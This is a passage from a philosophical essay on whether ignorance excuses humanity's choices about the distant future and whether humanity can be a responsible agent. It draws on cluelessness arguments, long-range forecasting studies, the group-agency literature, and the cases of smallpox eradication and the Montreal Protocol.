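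People are right to blame human agents and not the weather, and right to think that killing usually needs more justification than letting die. But they are wrong to apply these judgements to how bad a harm is or how much effort preventing it is worth. If a government has enough money either to prevent an oil spill that would kill 10,000 birds or to save 20,000 birds from a storm, but not both, it should save the 20,000 unless the spill would do other damage, and it can still prosecute the oil company.

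## How far a species can foresee, and what ignorance excuses

The governments that argued about the asteroid had unusually good information, since they knew the odds of an impact and the odds that a mission would prevent it. People who release a new technology have no such figures for its effects in three hundred years. If nobody can tell which choices would make the distant future better or worse, the premise about foresight is false, and humanity has the same excuse as the unlucky dam keeper.

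### Effects nobody can trace

Lenman (2000), in *Consequentialism and cluelessness*, gives the best-known argument that nobody can tell what all the consequences of an act will be. He imagines a bandit in what is now southern Germany, around 100 BC, who destroys a village but spares a pregnant woman on a whim. She turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Sparing her was the decent thing to do, but nobody could have guessed the consequences, and even today they could not all be listed.

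MIT OpenCourseWare's course handout *Notes on Lenman* (2009) sets out an argument that people can foresee only a tiny fraction of the consequences of their acts. Acts that affect who is born probably have enormous consequences that no one can trace, because a different child lives a different life and has different descendants. Many of the most important things people do affect who is born, and a great many trivial acts lead to other acts that do.

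In *Cluelessness* (2016), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves shows how trivial the act can be. Someone who helps an old lady across the road delays other people on the pavement by a few seconds, and they delay others. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and the change in timing will almost certainly mean they conceive a different child, as happened in the town with the buried tank. The helper then partly causes everything that child does.

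The number of people touched by such effects grows with each generation, so we can't expect the effects to fade with time. Greaves uses the mathematics of random walks to point out that the good and bad effects are also unlikely to cancel out. If an act has 10,000 later effects, each independent and equally likely to save a life or end one, the net result is on average about 80 lives saved or lost. With a million effects, it is about 800.

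Lenman argues against consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. Greaves replies that the problem affects other moral theories too, since any plausible one gives consequences some weight. It is particularly awkward for anyone who thinks humanity must steer its future, since steering aims at long-run effects.

### When unknown effects cancel

Suppose a paramedic restarts a stranger's heart. She saves one life for certain, but the later effects of his survival could be anything from 1,000 lives lost to 1,000 lives saved. She has no more reason to expect good effects than bad ones, so she gives each of the 2,001 whole numbers in that range the same chance. Once she counts the man himself, 1,001 of the possible outcomes are a net gain in lives, 999 are a net loss, and one is neither. She is therefore almost as likely to have done harm as good.

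But for each bad effect there is an equally likely good one, so the *expected* number of lives saved is exactly one. The unknown effects cancel only in her expectations, and the true total may be hundreds of lives either way. But her expectations are all she has to go on, so she should restart his heart.

Greaves calls this *simple cluelessness* and thinks it is harmless, because the story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century is no more plausible than one in which leaving her at the kerb leads to the same result. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that shares Lenman's title, agrees that stakes we cannot foresee, however high, do not undermine ordinary judgements of expected value.

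Lenman objects that this relies on the *principle of indifference*, the rule that two possibilities should get the same probability if there is no more reason to believe one than the other. The principle can give contradictory results. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and all you know is that its cover has a single colour. If you divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", the probability of red is one half, but if you divide them into ten colours, it is one tenth. Greaves answers that this refutes only an unrestricted version of the principle. Medical researchers use something like it whenever they start from a neutral assumption about whether a drug works, and few people would give up medicine to avoid the contradiction.

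Greaves is much more worried about a second kind of case. The Against Malaria Foundation gives out insecticide-treated bednets, and charity evaluators have ranked it highly because it prevents children's deaths cheaply. A child who survives adds to the population and may later have children. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be bad and that it would be good. These effects on other people could easily outweigh the benefit to the child. Greaves calls this *complex cluelessness*. A person has some reasons to think one option will tend to have much better distant effects, other reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them.

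The principle of indifference does not help here. Suppose that saving one child will later either save 1,000 lives, with probability *p*, or cost 1,000 lives. The expected total is 1 + 1,000(2*p* − 1). If *p* is exactly 50%, the total is one life saved, as it was for the paramedic. If *p* is 49%, the total is 19 lives lost. The act becomes harmful in expectation once *p* falls below 49.95%, so a shift of just 0.05 percentage points from even odds cancels the certain benefit of saving the child. A charity that finds good arguments for both 45% and 55% faces an expected total anywhere from 99 lives lost to 101 saved, and it cannot settle on 50% just because the experts disagree.

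Greaves suggests that someone in this position might rationally hold a set of probabilities rather than a single one. If some favour the bednets and others do not, it is unclear what the person may do. Perhaps either choice is permissible, or neither is, or there is no definite fact about it. Greaves thinks the last of these best explains why such choices feel so uncomfortable. But she also notes that choosing a job, voting to raise taxes and deciding whether to give up caffeine have the same structure, and most people make these choices without much anguish.

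That is a good reason not to be paralysed, but it doesn't support the premise about foresight, because a government that picks arbitrarily between two policies is not deliberately shaping the future.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she believes. The example of the paramedic shows why one might doubt the distinction. The paramedic's patient may also have children, so every argument about population applies to him too. Even if the unknown effects of moving one's hand balance perfectly, it is hard to be sure that those of saving a life do.

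### Possibilities nobody has thought of

The paramedic at least knew the range of possible effects, but often people don't. Around 1930 chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, began to replace the toxic and flammable gases in refrigerators, and they seemed very safe. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned only in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. A panel of chemists asked in 1930 to list everything that might go wrong, with a probability for each item, would have left out the most important one.

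Philosophers and economists call this condition *unawareness*. In a series of essays in 2025, Anthony DiGiovanni argued that it normally leaves people clueless when they try to do good for everyone, far into the future. They have never thought of many possible outcomes, and have thought of others only in vague terms such as "some new weapon". They have no reason to assume the outcomes they have missed are evenly divided between good and bad.

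In the same year, Sylvester Kollin and three colleagues proposed bracketing as a way to go on acting. Roughly, a person sets aside the effects that make her clueless and decides based on the rest. The charity would buy the bednets for the child's sake. This seems sensible for a charity, but the effects it sets aside will mostly be distant ones, so a person who always used bracketing would seldom act to shape the distant future.

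Unawareness matters less when people can describe an outcome without knowing what would cause it. A life insurer in 1970 had never heard of AIDS but could still price its policies, because it had records of how many people died at each age from all causes. Humanity has no such record of its own extinctions, but it can tell that a population is exposed to unforeseen dangers if, for example, it has only one isolated settlement or one food crop.

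The inventors of CFCs have the unlucky keeper's excuse. Manufacturers after 1974 did not, since by then someone had pointed at the gauge.

### How forecasts have fared

Whether people can forecast the long run is partly an empirical question, but there is little evidence, and a proper experiment takes at least ten years. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* observes that writers usually argue by picking a few old forecasts that look prescient or a few that failed badly.

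Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, had started one long before. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts that he had collected in 1988 and 1997. Thirteen people took part in the first round and 34 in the second. They gave the probability that various countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, participants also did the same for border changes and regions breaking away. The researchers chose these questions because nuclear status and borders change slowly. Over 25 years, changes occurred in 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions.

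Tetlock and colleagues used the Brier score, the square of the gap between a forecast and what happened. Zero is perfect, and someone who always answers "50%" gets 0.25. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and other educated forecasters 0.057. The specialists also beat a formula that always predicted the true average rate of change, which nobody could have known at the time. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the other forecasters.

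Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage, scoring 0.097 to non-specialists' 0.092, a difference too small to mean anything. Error also grew about two and a half times as fast as it did for nuclear weapons as forecasts looked further ahead. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up, reports how well the forecasters separated countries that changed from those that did not, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Nuclear specialists scored 0.97 even at 25 years, while the best score on borders was 0.86, at only five years.

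These results show that foresight does not always run out within a few years. But the researchers say they made success more likely by asking easy questions about a placid period. Few people took part, they spent about a minute on each country, and 65% of their answers were zero. Forecasters can also have a good record on ordinary events and still badly misjudge the risk of a catastrophe. In 1997 the specialists put the chance of nuclear war within 25 years at 11%, and the others put it at 18%, so the specialists scored better when no war came. They would have scored worse if a war had broken out before 2007.

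The forecasters also tended to raise their estimates too little for longer periods. If the years are independent, a 1% annual risk becomes a 63.4% risk over a century, so people who think of it as "about 1%" will badly underestimate the risk they are leaving to their grandchildren.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, with which Tetlock is affiliated, brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, to forecast threats to humanity. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by 2025. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four AI outcomes, this one and the results of three language model tests, superforecasters had given an average chance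 of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%.

The same people overestimated progress in green technology. Experts' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. So telling forecasters to expect faster change next time would not be enough. Individually, they also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend.

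The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their beliefs about long-range risks, so knowing who was right about 2025 does little to show whom to trust about 2100. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes another project, in which people worried about AI and people sceptical of the danger tried to resolve their disagreement. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other.

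These numbers differ by a factor of more than 160, which suggests that nobody knows the real risk, but even the lower one matters for the question of responsibility. If the catastrophe killed everyone, a 0.12% chance would mean nearly ten million expected deaths among people now alive. The keeper who gambled with a village imposed a far greater risk on each person, but on only fifty people. A sceptic can reasonably say that 0.12% is a guess, or that no precaution would lower it, but her own figure is too high for her to dismiss the risk as negligible.

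### Early ignorance and late control

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a difficulty that better forecasting would ease but probably not remove. When a technology is new, people could change it easily, but they do not know enough about its effects to see why they should. By the time they know, the technology has become part of ordinary life, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example is the motor car. In the first decade of the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads. By the time later generations learned how cars contributed to smog, suburban growth and climate change, whole cities depended on them.

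The *Collingridge dilemma* raises a difficulty for the argument about humanity because the bridge principle applies to agents who have foresight and control at the same time. If Collingridge is right, people tend to have control first and foresight later, so the two premises could each be true at some point but seldom at the same time.

This tendency has exceptions. CFCs were in refrigerators and spray cans all over the world when Molina and Rowland published their warning, and in 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to start phasing them out. The warning still helped because manufacturers could develop substitutes and the ozone layer could recover. Late knowledge is useful if the damage is slow and people can still undo it, but not if the first clear evidence of a harm is human extinction.

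### Making and imagining

People can also know about a danger without taking it in. In the 1950s, Günther Anders argued in *Commandments in the Atomic Age* that humans could now make things whose effects they could not imagine. He thought a man could repent of one murder and perhaps imagine ten, but that destroying a hundred thousand people "causes no difficulties whatsoever". Dawsey (2026) explains in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence* that Anders called this difference between making and imagining the Promethean gap, after the Titan who gave humans fire, and that he found similar gaps between doing and feeling and between knowledge and conscience.

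Anders did not blame anyone for having a small imagination. Compact's *Gunther Anders, the Philosopher at the End of the World* likewise presents the gap as a limit on human capacities, not a moral deformity. But Anders thought this limit stops being an excuse once people know that they are affecting the remote future. If they then carry on as though they didn't know, they commit "criminal negligence". He thought they have a duty to stretch their imagination and their feelings, and he told his readers to begin every morning with the thought "Atom". He also thought they must not leave the matter to politicians and generals, who are no better at imagining the end of the world than anyone else.

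Anders is right that people should stretch their imaginations, but foresight needs less imagination than he supposes. People can act on numbers instead. An official who approves a vaccine so that 600 children will die instead of 1,000 does not have to picture any of them. The keeper who knows that the village will flood could hardly excuse himself by saying that he felt nothing. Anders describes an obstacle that often explains why people fail to act on what they know, but it seldom excuses them.

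Dawsey instead objects that if the failure lies in human nature, it belongs equally to everyone, and Anders overlooks who owns the factories and profits from what they make.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that many people who build advanced AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone within a decade. A New York Times editorial responded by recalling the control of nuclear weapons and arguing that society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to". An essay in Prospect objected that the editorial had skipped the hard part, how a society comes to see a danger as real before anything has happened. People can picture the mushroom cloud of a nuclear war or the morgues of a pandemic, but they discuss losing control of AI in terms of probabilities and model behaviour. The benefits of AI, such as cured diseases and cities in space, are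 much easier to picture.

This may overstate how hard the danger is to imagine. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot" in 1920, ends with nearly all of humanity dead at the robots' hands, and film-makers have retold the story ever since. People may know the scenario so well from fiction that they find it hard to treat as a forecast. Either way, we can infer little about an outcome's likelihood from how vivid it is.

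### Giving the worse forecast priority

Hans Jonas, like Anders, thought people had a duty to picture distant harms and let themselves feel afraid. He admitted that forecasts would be unreliable, so in *The Imperative of Responsibility* he proposed that when a hopeful forecast and a gloomy one conflict over a matter of great importance, people should give more weight to the gloomy one.

His main reason is that technology proceeds differently from evolution. Natural selection works by small steps, so many mistakes can occur without any one of them putting everything at risk. Large technical projects take big steps quickly, which leaves little time to correct errors. They also gather momentum, so people who freely began one may no longer be free to stop it.

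Jonas also absolutely forbids anyone to gamble with the existence of humanity as a whole, or with whatever makes its life human. A person may gamble with his own possessions, and he can't avoid gambling a little with other people's, since nearly every act affects someone else. Jonas argues that people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil, so a statesman may risk his nation's future in a war to save it from destruction, but not to win something splendid.

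The obvious objection to Jonas is that doing nothing also has bad forecasts. In 1994 Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned that a system for pushing dangerous asteroids away from the Earth could also push harmless ones towards it. If we build such a system, the worst forecast is that a madman uses it to end civilisation. If we don't, it is that a large asteroid arrives and we cannot stop it. If we judge each option only by its worst forecast, Jonas forbids both. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, quoted in Prospect, objects similarly that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives".

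Jonas has a better answer to Andreessen than to Sagan and Ostro. If people die of a disease because its cure is delayed, that is a serious loss, and curing others later doesn't make up for it. But humanity survives the delay. If going faster carries a real risk of killing everyone and going slower does not, we can use Jonas's rule of looking at the worst case to choose between them. With the asteroids, both options carry that risk, so we have to ask how likely each disaster is, and the rule doesn't help us judge that.

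Probabilities matter even when only one option is dangerous. Imagine a medicine that would save a million people but has a one-in-a-billion chance of starting a plague that kills everyone. Counting only people now alive, the expected toll of the plague is about eight deaths. Jonas's ban would still forbid the medicine, which is hard to accept. Counting everyone who might otherwise be born could make the expected loss larger than the million lives saved, but then almost any act would need the same scrutiny. The ban is more convincing as a strong presumption that applies when someone can describe how an act could destroy everything and there is some evidence that it might. People could then set the presumption aside only to avoid a loss of the same kind.

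### The duty to find out

The other reply to ignorance is to reduce it. The careless keeper's ignorance was culpable because he could have read the gauge in his hut, and humanity can also check for some dangers. In 1998 NASA took on the task of finding at least 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and by 2011 it had done so. If one of those asteroids had hit in 1950, nobody would have been at fault, but a government that could have paid for the survey in 2000 and didn't would have had less of an excuse.

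The charity that was unsure about its bednets could gain a lot by finding out more before it acts. Suppose it gives equal weight to the two views of *p*, so that saving the child is equally likely to save 101 lives in expectation or to lose 99. If it acts now, it can expect to save one life. If it first commissions a study that settles which view is right, it can go ahead only in the good case, and the expected gain rises to 50.5 lives. It should accept considerable delay and expense for such a study. The duty to find out lapses if the study could not change the decision or if the answer would come too late, which is why the paramedic should not stop to do research.

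Some knowledge is dangerous to acquire. A laboratory could alter a virus to learn which changes would make it spread more easily. Anders noticed that people would still know how to build atomic bombs even if every bomb and every drawing of one disappeared. A duty to find out therefore cannot require learning everything by any means.

Collingridge advised people who can't learn a technology's effects in advance to make decisions they can correct, look for errors afterward, prefer options whose mistakes do little harm, and avoid depending on one system that would take decades to replace. A town that is unsure whether it will need a valley for water can leave it unflooded and decide later. If it floods the valley and a rare orchid dies out, a later council can't reverse the loss.

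Keeping options open has drawbacks, and some options are better closed. Nobody benefits when a government keeps the option of using smallpox as a weapon. The options that deserve protection are the ones later people would need to notice and correct our mistakes.

### Losses that last

Lenman's difficulty arises because later events multiply an act's effects in unpredictable directions. Extinction ends this process. If everyone dies in 2100, nobody will be alive in 2200 to make up for it, and forecasters don't have to work out which elections or marriages would have followed. Under the narrower bridge principle, people should prevent terrible outcomes, whatever the overall balance of good and bad in the universe. The deaths of eight billion people would be terrible even if no later generation would have existed, so the principle applies even if we can't tell whether future lives would have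 been good.

Smaller losses can be permanent too. A bird species that dies out this year will still be extinct in 2326, and engineers can estimate how fast the buried tank will corrode, whoever is in government. Such forecasts rely more on chemistry and biology than on the politics of borders. Tetlock and colleagues found that expertise gave no advantage in forecasting border politics, and that errors grew the further ahead people forecast.

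It is much easier to see that a loss would be permanent than to see which choices make it more likely. People can sometimes tell which choices do so without knowing the odds. Nobody knows the chance that smallpox will escape from the two laboratories that officially still hold it, but guarding the freezers plainly lowers it. For some technologies, informed people disagree even about whether going ahead would make humanity safer, and then people's main duty is to find out and to avoid steps that cannot be reversed. The premise about foresight is therefore true only of choices where the loss would last and people have some evidence about which option makes it less likely.

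Outside that class, ignorance excuses a great deal. People alive today cannot tell which governments, faiths or kinds of music their choices will favour in 2326, so they will not be to blame if their descendants dislike the results. The council cannot offer Clara the same excuse if it has read the engineers' report and leaves the tank where it is.

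## Whether humanity can be an agent that bears responsibility

The fourth premise of the argument is that humanity, or some part of it, is an agent that can bear responsibility for the long-run future. It looks doubtful that humanity as a whole is such an agent. The town council can answer for the buried tank because it can make decisions as a council. It hears the engineers, takes a vote and signs a contract, and if it leaves the tank where it is, people can demand its reasons. Humanity as a whole has never made a decision in this way. It includes the councillors, their opponents, newborn babies and billions of people who have never heard of the town.

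### What makes a group an agent

A *group agent* is a group organised so that it can form judgements and act on them as a single body. *Group agency* (List and Pettit, 2011) argues that such agents exist, and that talk about what a company wants is not just loose talk about its staff.

They require a group, like any other agent, to have beliefs about how things are, to have goals, and to be able to pursue those goals in light of its beliefs. List (2019) admits in *Group Responsibility* that even a thermostat just about qualifies, since it registers the temperature, has a target and turns on the heating. A company is a more convincing case. A refrigerator manufacturer can officially expect demand to fall, and close a factory, even though half its board privately expects a good year.

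List's main evidence that group agents are real is that social scientists need them in their explanations. Economists explain what firms do by the firms' beliefs and aims, and strategists explained the Cold War in the same way. Sceptics reply that members often vote tactically to get the result they want, so an explanation that refers only to the group leaves out how it reached its view. This is a fair point about explanation, but it matters less for responsibility, since a company owes its workers redundancy pay however the factions on its board arrived at the decision.

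List thinks a group can bear responsibility only if it can judge whether its own choices are right or wrong and be guided by that judgement, has the relevant information, and has control over what it does. The last two requirements are the epistemic and control conditions applied to groups. A thermostat does not meet all of these requirements, but a shipping company could, for example by having a safety committee that receives reports from its ships and can stop one from sailing.

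In 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, and nearly two hundred people died. An inquiry found the company sloppy at every level, but the law could not assign any individual a share of responsibility that matched the harm. List thinks that the company itself can be responsible in a case like this. He also suggests that powerful organisations in dangerous trades should get a licence only if they show that they are organised well enough to be held responsible. But he does not think that someone is responsible for every disaster. If an unforeseeable flow of pedestrians leads to a stampede, and neither they nor the police did anything wrong, nobody is responsible, and the crowd is too unorganised to be responsible itself.

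Humanity looks more like the pedestrians than the ferry company, but it has some organisation, including the United Nations and several hundred treaties. Whether it can be an agent that bears responsibility therefore depends on what organisation has to achieve.

### Votes that contradict each other

Suppose a committee of three has to decide whether to act against some threat. Its members agree that they should act if the threat is serious and action is feasible, and otherwise not.

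| | Is the threat serious? | Is action feasible? | Should we act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bill | Yes | No | No |
| Carol | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The committee decides, by two votes to one each time, that the threat is serious, that action is feasible and that it should do nothing. These positions are inconsistent, even though each member's own views are consistent. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*.

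The committee can avoid this problem by voting only on the two premises and drawing the conclusion from them. It will then act, against the wishes of Bill and Carol. It can instead vote only on the conclusion, in which case it will do nothing. But it cannot then justify its inaction by saying that the threat was minor or that nothing would have worked, because a majority rejects each claim.

List describes a court in which the conflict is sharper. The defendant is liable for breach of contract only if he did the act, the contract prohibited it and the contract was valid. Each of the three judges rejects a different one of these conditions and accepts the other two, so each condition has majority support. If the court votes on the conditions separately, it finds the defendant liable, even though every judge thinks he is not.

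The difficulty extends beyond committees of three. List reports a general result that a democratic group that follows the majority on each of several logically connected questions cannot be sure of staying consistent. To keep its views consistent, a group must sometimes overrule most of its members. It therefore needs a rule that its members accept for deciding which majority vote to set aside, and having such a rule is much of what makes a group an agent rather than a crowd.

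Humanity has no such rule. In the UN General Assembly, India and Tuvalu have one vote each, and resolutions on most matters outside the UN's own affairs are only recommendations. The Security Council can bind states on matters of peace and security, but any of its five permanent members can veto a decision. Treaties normally bind only the states that join them. No body has the authority to make governments resolve conflicts between what they have accepted in one place and what they have refused in another.

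The Paris climate conference of December 2015 is a good example. Governments agreed to hold global warming well below 2°C. In the decision that adopted the agreement, they also noted that their pledges would put emissions at about 55 billion tonnes in 2030, and that keeping warming below 2°C would require cutting emissions to about 40 billion. The outcome was similar to a discursive dilemma, although no vote produced it. The governments accepted both the goal and the estimate of what it required, but their combined pledges fell short.

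People are inconsistent too. A man who resolves to lose weight and then orders a pudding is still an agent, because he can give up the pudding or the diet if his wife points out the conflict. When somebody pointed out the gap in Paris, each government could truthfully say that its own pledge was only a small part of the total. Humanity is therefore not currently a group agent, although many of the states, companies and agencies within it are.

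### Responsibility without a group agent

Some philosophers think that even an unorganised group can have duties. Virginia Held made the classic case in her 1970 paper "Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?"

Held imagines seven strangers in an underground carriage. One of them begins to strangle another, and the remaining five sit and watch, although together they could easily overpower the attacker. Held thinks that the five can be to blame as a collection, because any reasonable person could see what they should do. In her other example, a building collapses on a quiet street and traps a man who is bleeding. Three passers-by could free him if they worked together, but they disagree about how, and he dies while they argue. Held blames them for failing to settle on some way of deciding, but not for failing to use a particular way of freeing him, since none was obviously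 right.

Schmid, discussing a version of Held's example, bases the strangers' blame on what they know. If they have the right sort of practical knowledge of what they should be doing together, they are a suitable target for blame even though they never organised.

It is unclear what blaming the collection adds to blaming its members. If four of the five passengers call on the others to help and the fifth hides behind his newspaper, it would be unfair to blame all five alike. Held herself, in a passage that List quotes, says that if a random collection is responsible, then each member seems to be responsible too, whereas an organised group can be responsible even if some of its members are not.

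Held's argument also applies much better to five passengers in a railway carriage than to all of humanity. The passengers can see one another and agree on a plan in seconds, but a farmer in Malawi has no way to organise eight billion people. The argument does apply very well to the governments that disagreed about who should pay for the asteroid mission. They were in almost the same position as the three passers-by, since they knew about the danger, could talk to one another, and could have adopted a rule for sharing the cost.

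In *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection*, Wringe goes further and defends obligations that fall on everyone in the world together. He accepts that the world's population is probably not an agent, but argues that it can still have obligations.

One argument against Wringe is that "ought implies can" and only an agent can do anything. Wringe answers that someone with an empty wallet still ought to repay a loan if he can go to the bank, and likewise an unorganised group may be able to organise itself. It need not already be an agent to do so, since otherwise no group agent could ever have come into existence. In a later paper, *Global Obligations, Collective Capacities, and 'Ought Implies Can'* (2018), Wringe adds that the principle needs care when it concerns several people at once. Four removal men may be able to lift a piano together although none can lift it alone, and we need not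 suppose that they form an additional agent.

The other argument is that a claim about duty must be addressed to somebody who can think about it and respond. Wringe agrees, but he denies that the person addressed must be the one who has the duty. If small children ought not to be noisy in a theatre, we address their parents, who have a different duty, to keep the children quiet. He suggests that the German people may have had a duty in 1945 to hold Nazi criminals to account, even though no German state existed that could do it. No individual could put anyone on trial, but individuals could help to build a state with proper courts.

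Parents are in charge of their children, but nobody is in charge of humanity, which weakens the comparison. People with no influence over one another are poorly placed to carry out humanity's duties. It is also not obvious that humanity can do everything its members could do if they all cooperated. Albertzart observes that a person who cannot run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds cannot have a duty to do so, and that the same limit seems to apply to what people can do jointly. In one sense, eight billion people could end war tomorrow by all refusing to fight, but that ability is a poor basis for a duty because nobody knows how to get them all to refuse.

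Stephanie Collins rejects obligations of this kind. In *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013), she argues that only moral agents can have duties to act, so a group can have them only if it is structured enough to be an agent. Nor can an individual have a duty to do what only a group could do. But individuals can have *collectivisation duties*, duties to take steps towards forming a group that can act. In Held's street example, each passer-by ought to propose a plan or agree to follow someone else's. Collins's later book, which Gendreau reviews in *Group Duties* (2020), sets out a fuller scheme that divides groups into combinations, coalitions and collectives, of which only collectives have a shared procedure for making decisions.

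Collins's account seems to excuse people too easily when nobody expects anyone else to help. Suppose each of the three passers-by correctly believes that the other two will refuse. Proposing a plan would be useless, so none of them has a duty to propose one. The man dies, although they could have saved him in a minute, and no one has neglected a duty. Collins can reply that each of them ought to have shown that he was willing to help, which would have taken only a few words. If all three had done so, their beliefs about each other would have been false.

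Given that reply, Collins and Wringe ask nearly the same things of individuals. Both want them to help build organisations that can deal with problems no individual can solve. They disagree about whether humanity has a further duty of its own. Wringe (2025) argues in *What Can We Do?* that people can appropriately feel a kind of collective regret about harms that no existing agent could have prevented, if they could have formed an agent that would have prevented them. He is probably right about regret. But it is hard to think of anything a duty of humanity would require someone to do that Collins's account doesn't already require, so her account is simpler to work with.

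In *Responsibility for Justice*, published in 2011 after her death, the political philosopher Iris Marion Young examines responsibility through a case of injustice. She describes Sandy, a mother of two whose landlord sells the building. Sandy needs a flat near a bus route to her job but cannot find one, so she buys a car and finds a flat further out, then learns she must pay three months' rent in advance. She faces homelessness, even though the landlords and officials she dealt with all followed the rules and some were kind.

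Young calls this *structural injustice*. Many people, acting within accepted rules, maintain a housing market that puts people like Sandy at risk. Young argues that participants share a responsibility to change it, which they can meet only by acting with others. This responsibility is forward-looking, and she insists that it carries no blame. Schwenkenbecher (2013) quotes her view that responsibility is "more outcome oriented" than duty, and notes that it also leaves people more discretion about what to do.

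Martha Nussbaum objects, in her foreword to the book, that Young cannot exclude blame indefinitely. If someone has a responsibility to work for better housing and does nothing for thirty years, she has failed to do what she ought to have done, and it is odd to say that she is not at fault. Nussbaum seems right, since Hart's sea captain was to blame for the same kind of neglect. Young's account is also too narrow for the argument about humanity, because it makes people responsible for injustices they help to produce, which leaves out natural threats such as asteroids.

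### Who "humanity" is

In *The Abolition of Man*, his 1943 lectures, the British writer C. S. Lewis complained that talk of humanity's growing power conceals who has it. Man's power over nature, he wrote, turns out to be "a power exercised by some men over other men with Nature as its instrument". He pointed out that the owner of a plane or a radio station can refuse to let others use it, and that ordinary people are targets for both bombs and propaganda. Contraception, he added, gives the living power over who will exist after them.

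Lewis worried most about this last kind of power. If one generation learned to shape its descendants' minds by eugenics and scientific education, everyone born later would be weaker, because they would be what their ancestors had made them. A few hundred planners, rather than the whole generation, would do the shaping, and they would rule over billions of people who could not answer back.

Not all power over nature works this way. A government that has a smallpox vaccine can withhold it from a rebellious province, which is Lewis's point. But if the government vaccinates everyone, the people it protects have more control over their lives than their grandparents did, and so will their children. Lewis's point about the word "man" is stronger. When Huxley wrote that man must direct evolution and ought to improve his own quality, it was fair to ask which men would direct it and which would need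 improving.

Historians of climate change had a similar dispute. In *The Climate of History* (2009), Dipesh Chakrabarty argued that humans have become a geological force, and that a history of capitalism alone cannot account for this. He concluded that historians also have to think about humans as a species, although he granted that nobody experiences being a species. He added that the rich will have no way to escape this crisis, unlike earlier ones.

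Andreas Malm and Alf Hornborg replied in *The geology of mankind?* (2014) that humanity did not adopt steam power as a species. A small number of British manufacturers adopted it because it served their interests, and the rest of humanity had no say. By their figures, in the early twenty-first century the richest 7% of people produced half of all carbon dioxide emissions and the poorest 45% produced 7%, so an average person in the rich group emitted about 46 times as much as one in the poor group. To show that some people do have lifeboats, Malm and Hornborg cite Hurricane Katrina, which affected the black and white neighbourhoods of New Orleans very differently.

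Chakrabarty answered that warming depends on total emissions. If the same number of people had shared wealth more equally and still run their economies on coal and oil, emissions would have been higher and the crisis worse. This is true, and it is why poor countries' future energy supplies matter so much. But it concerns what causes warming. Total emissions don't determine who ought to pay for sea walls, so Malm and Hornborg have the stronger argument about responsibility.

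The philosopher Toby Ord knows these objections but still speaks of humanity as an agent. In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about risks to humanity's survival, he asks what humanity would do if it were a coherent agent, or what all of us would do if we were well enough coordinated and had our long-term interests at heart. He concedes that this idealisation hides conflicts of interest and the difficulty of getting people to cooperate. He thinks it is useful because it reveals problems that are missed when each person or country considers only its own position.

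Suppose that a defence against some catastrophe would cost £5 billion and be worth £100 billion to the world. A country that receives 1% of the benefits would gain £1 billion, so a finance minister who thinks only of his own country will refuse to pay for it. If every minister reasons this way, nobody builds the defence, even though it is worth twenty times its cost. Someone who asks what humanity should do will readily see that this is a mistake.

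So Ord's device is a good way to find out what needs doing, but it is misleading when people use it to decide who should do the work. A planner may ask what would be best for a town if all its residents agreed, and conclude that it needs a bypass. That conclusion doesn't show whose garden the road should go through, or that she has any authority to build it.

### Three attempts at control

If humanity is not an agent, perhaps parts of it can still organise themselves well enough to control what happens to the rest. The best evidence of whether they can is the results of past attempts.

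Smallpox killed perhaps 300 million people in the twentieth century. In 1958 the Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed that the World Health Organization eradicate it, and the organisation's member states agreed the following year. Little happened at first. In 1966 they approved a budget for an intensified campaign by only two votes. When the campaign began in 1967, the disease was infecting 10 to 15 million people a year. An American, Donald Henderson, ran the programme, and the vaccine came largely from the Soviet Union. Health workers searched for outbreaks and vaccinated everyone around each case. The last person to catch smallpox naturally was a hospital cook in Somalia, in October 1977. The WHO declared the disease eradicated in May 1980, after a campaign that cost about $300 million.

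The Montreal Protocol also began modestly. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed it at the conference in September 1987, with the original target of halving CFC use by the end of the century. The parties tightened this to a complete phase-out in 1990. They also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside, which gave those countries a reason to join, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty. Countries have since phased out about 99% of the substances it controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066. This was steering in the full sense, because American officials who weighed the costs and benefits had counted skin cancers among people born as late as 2075.

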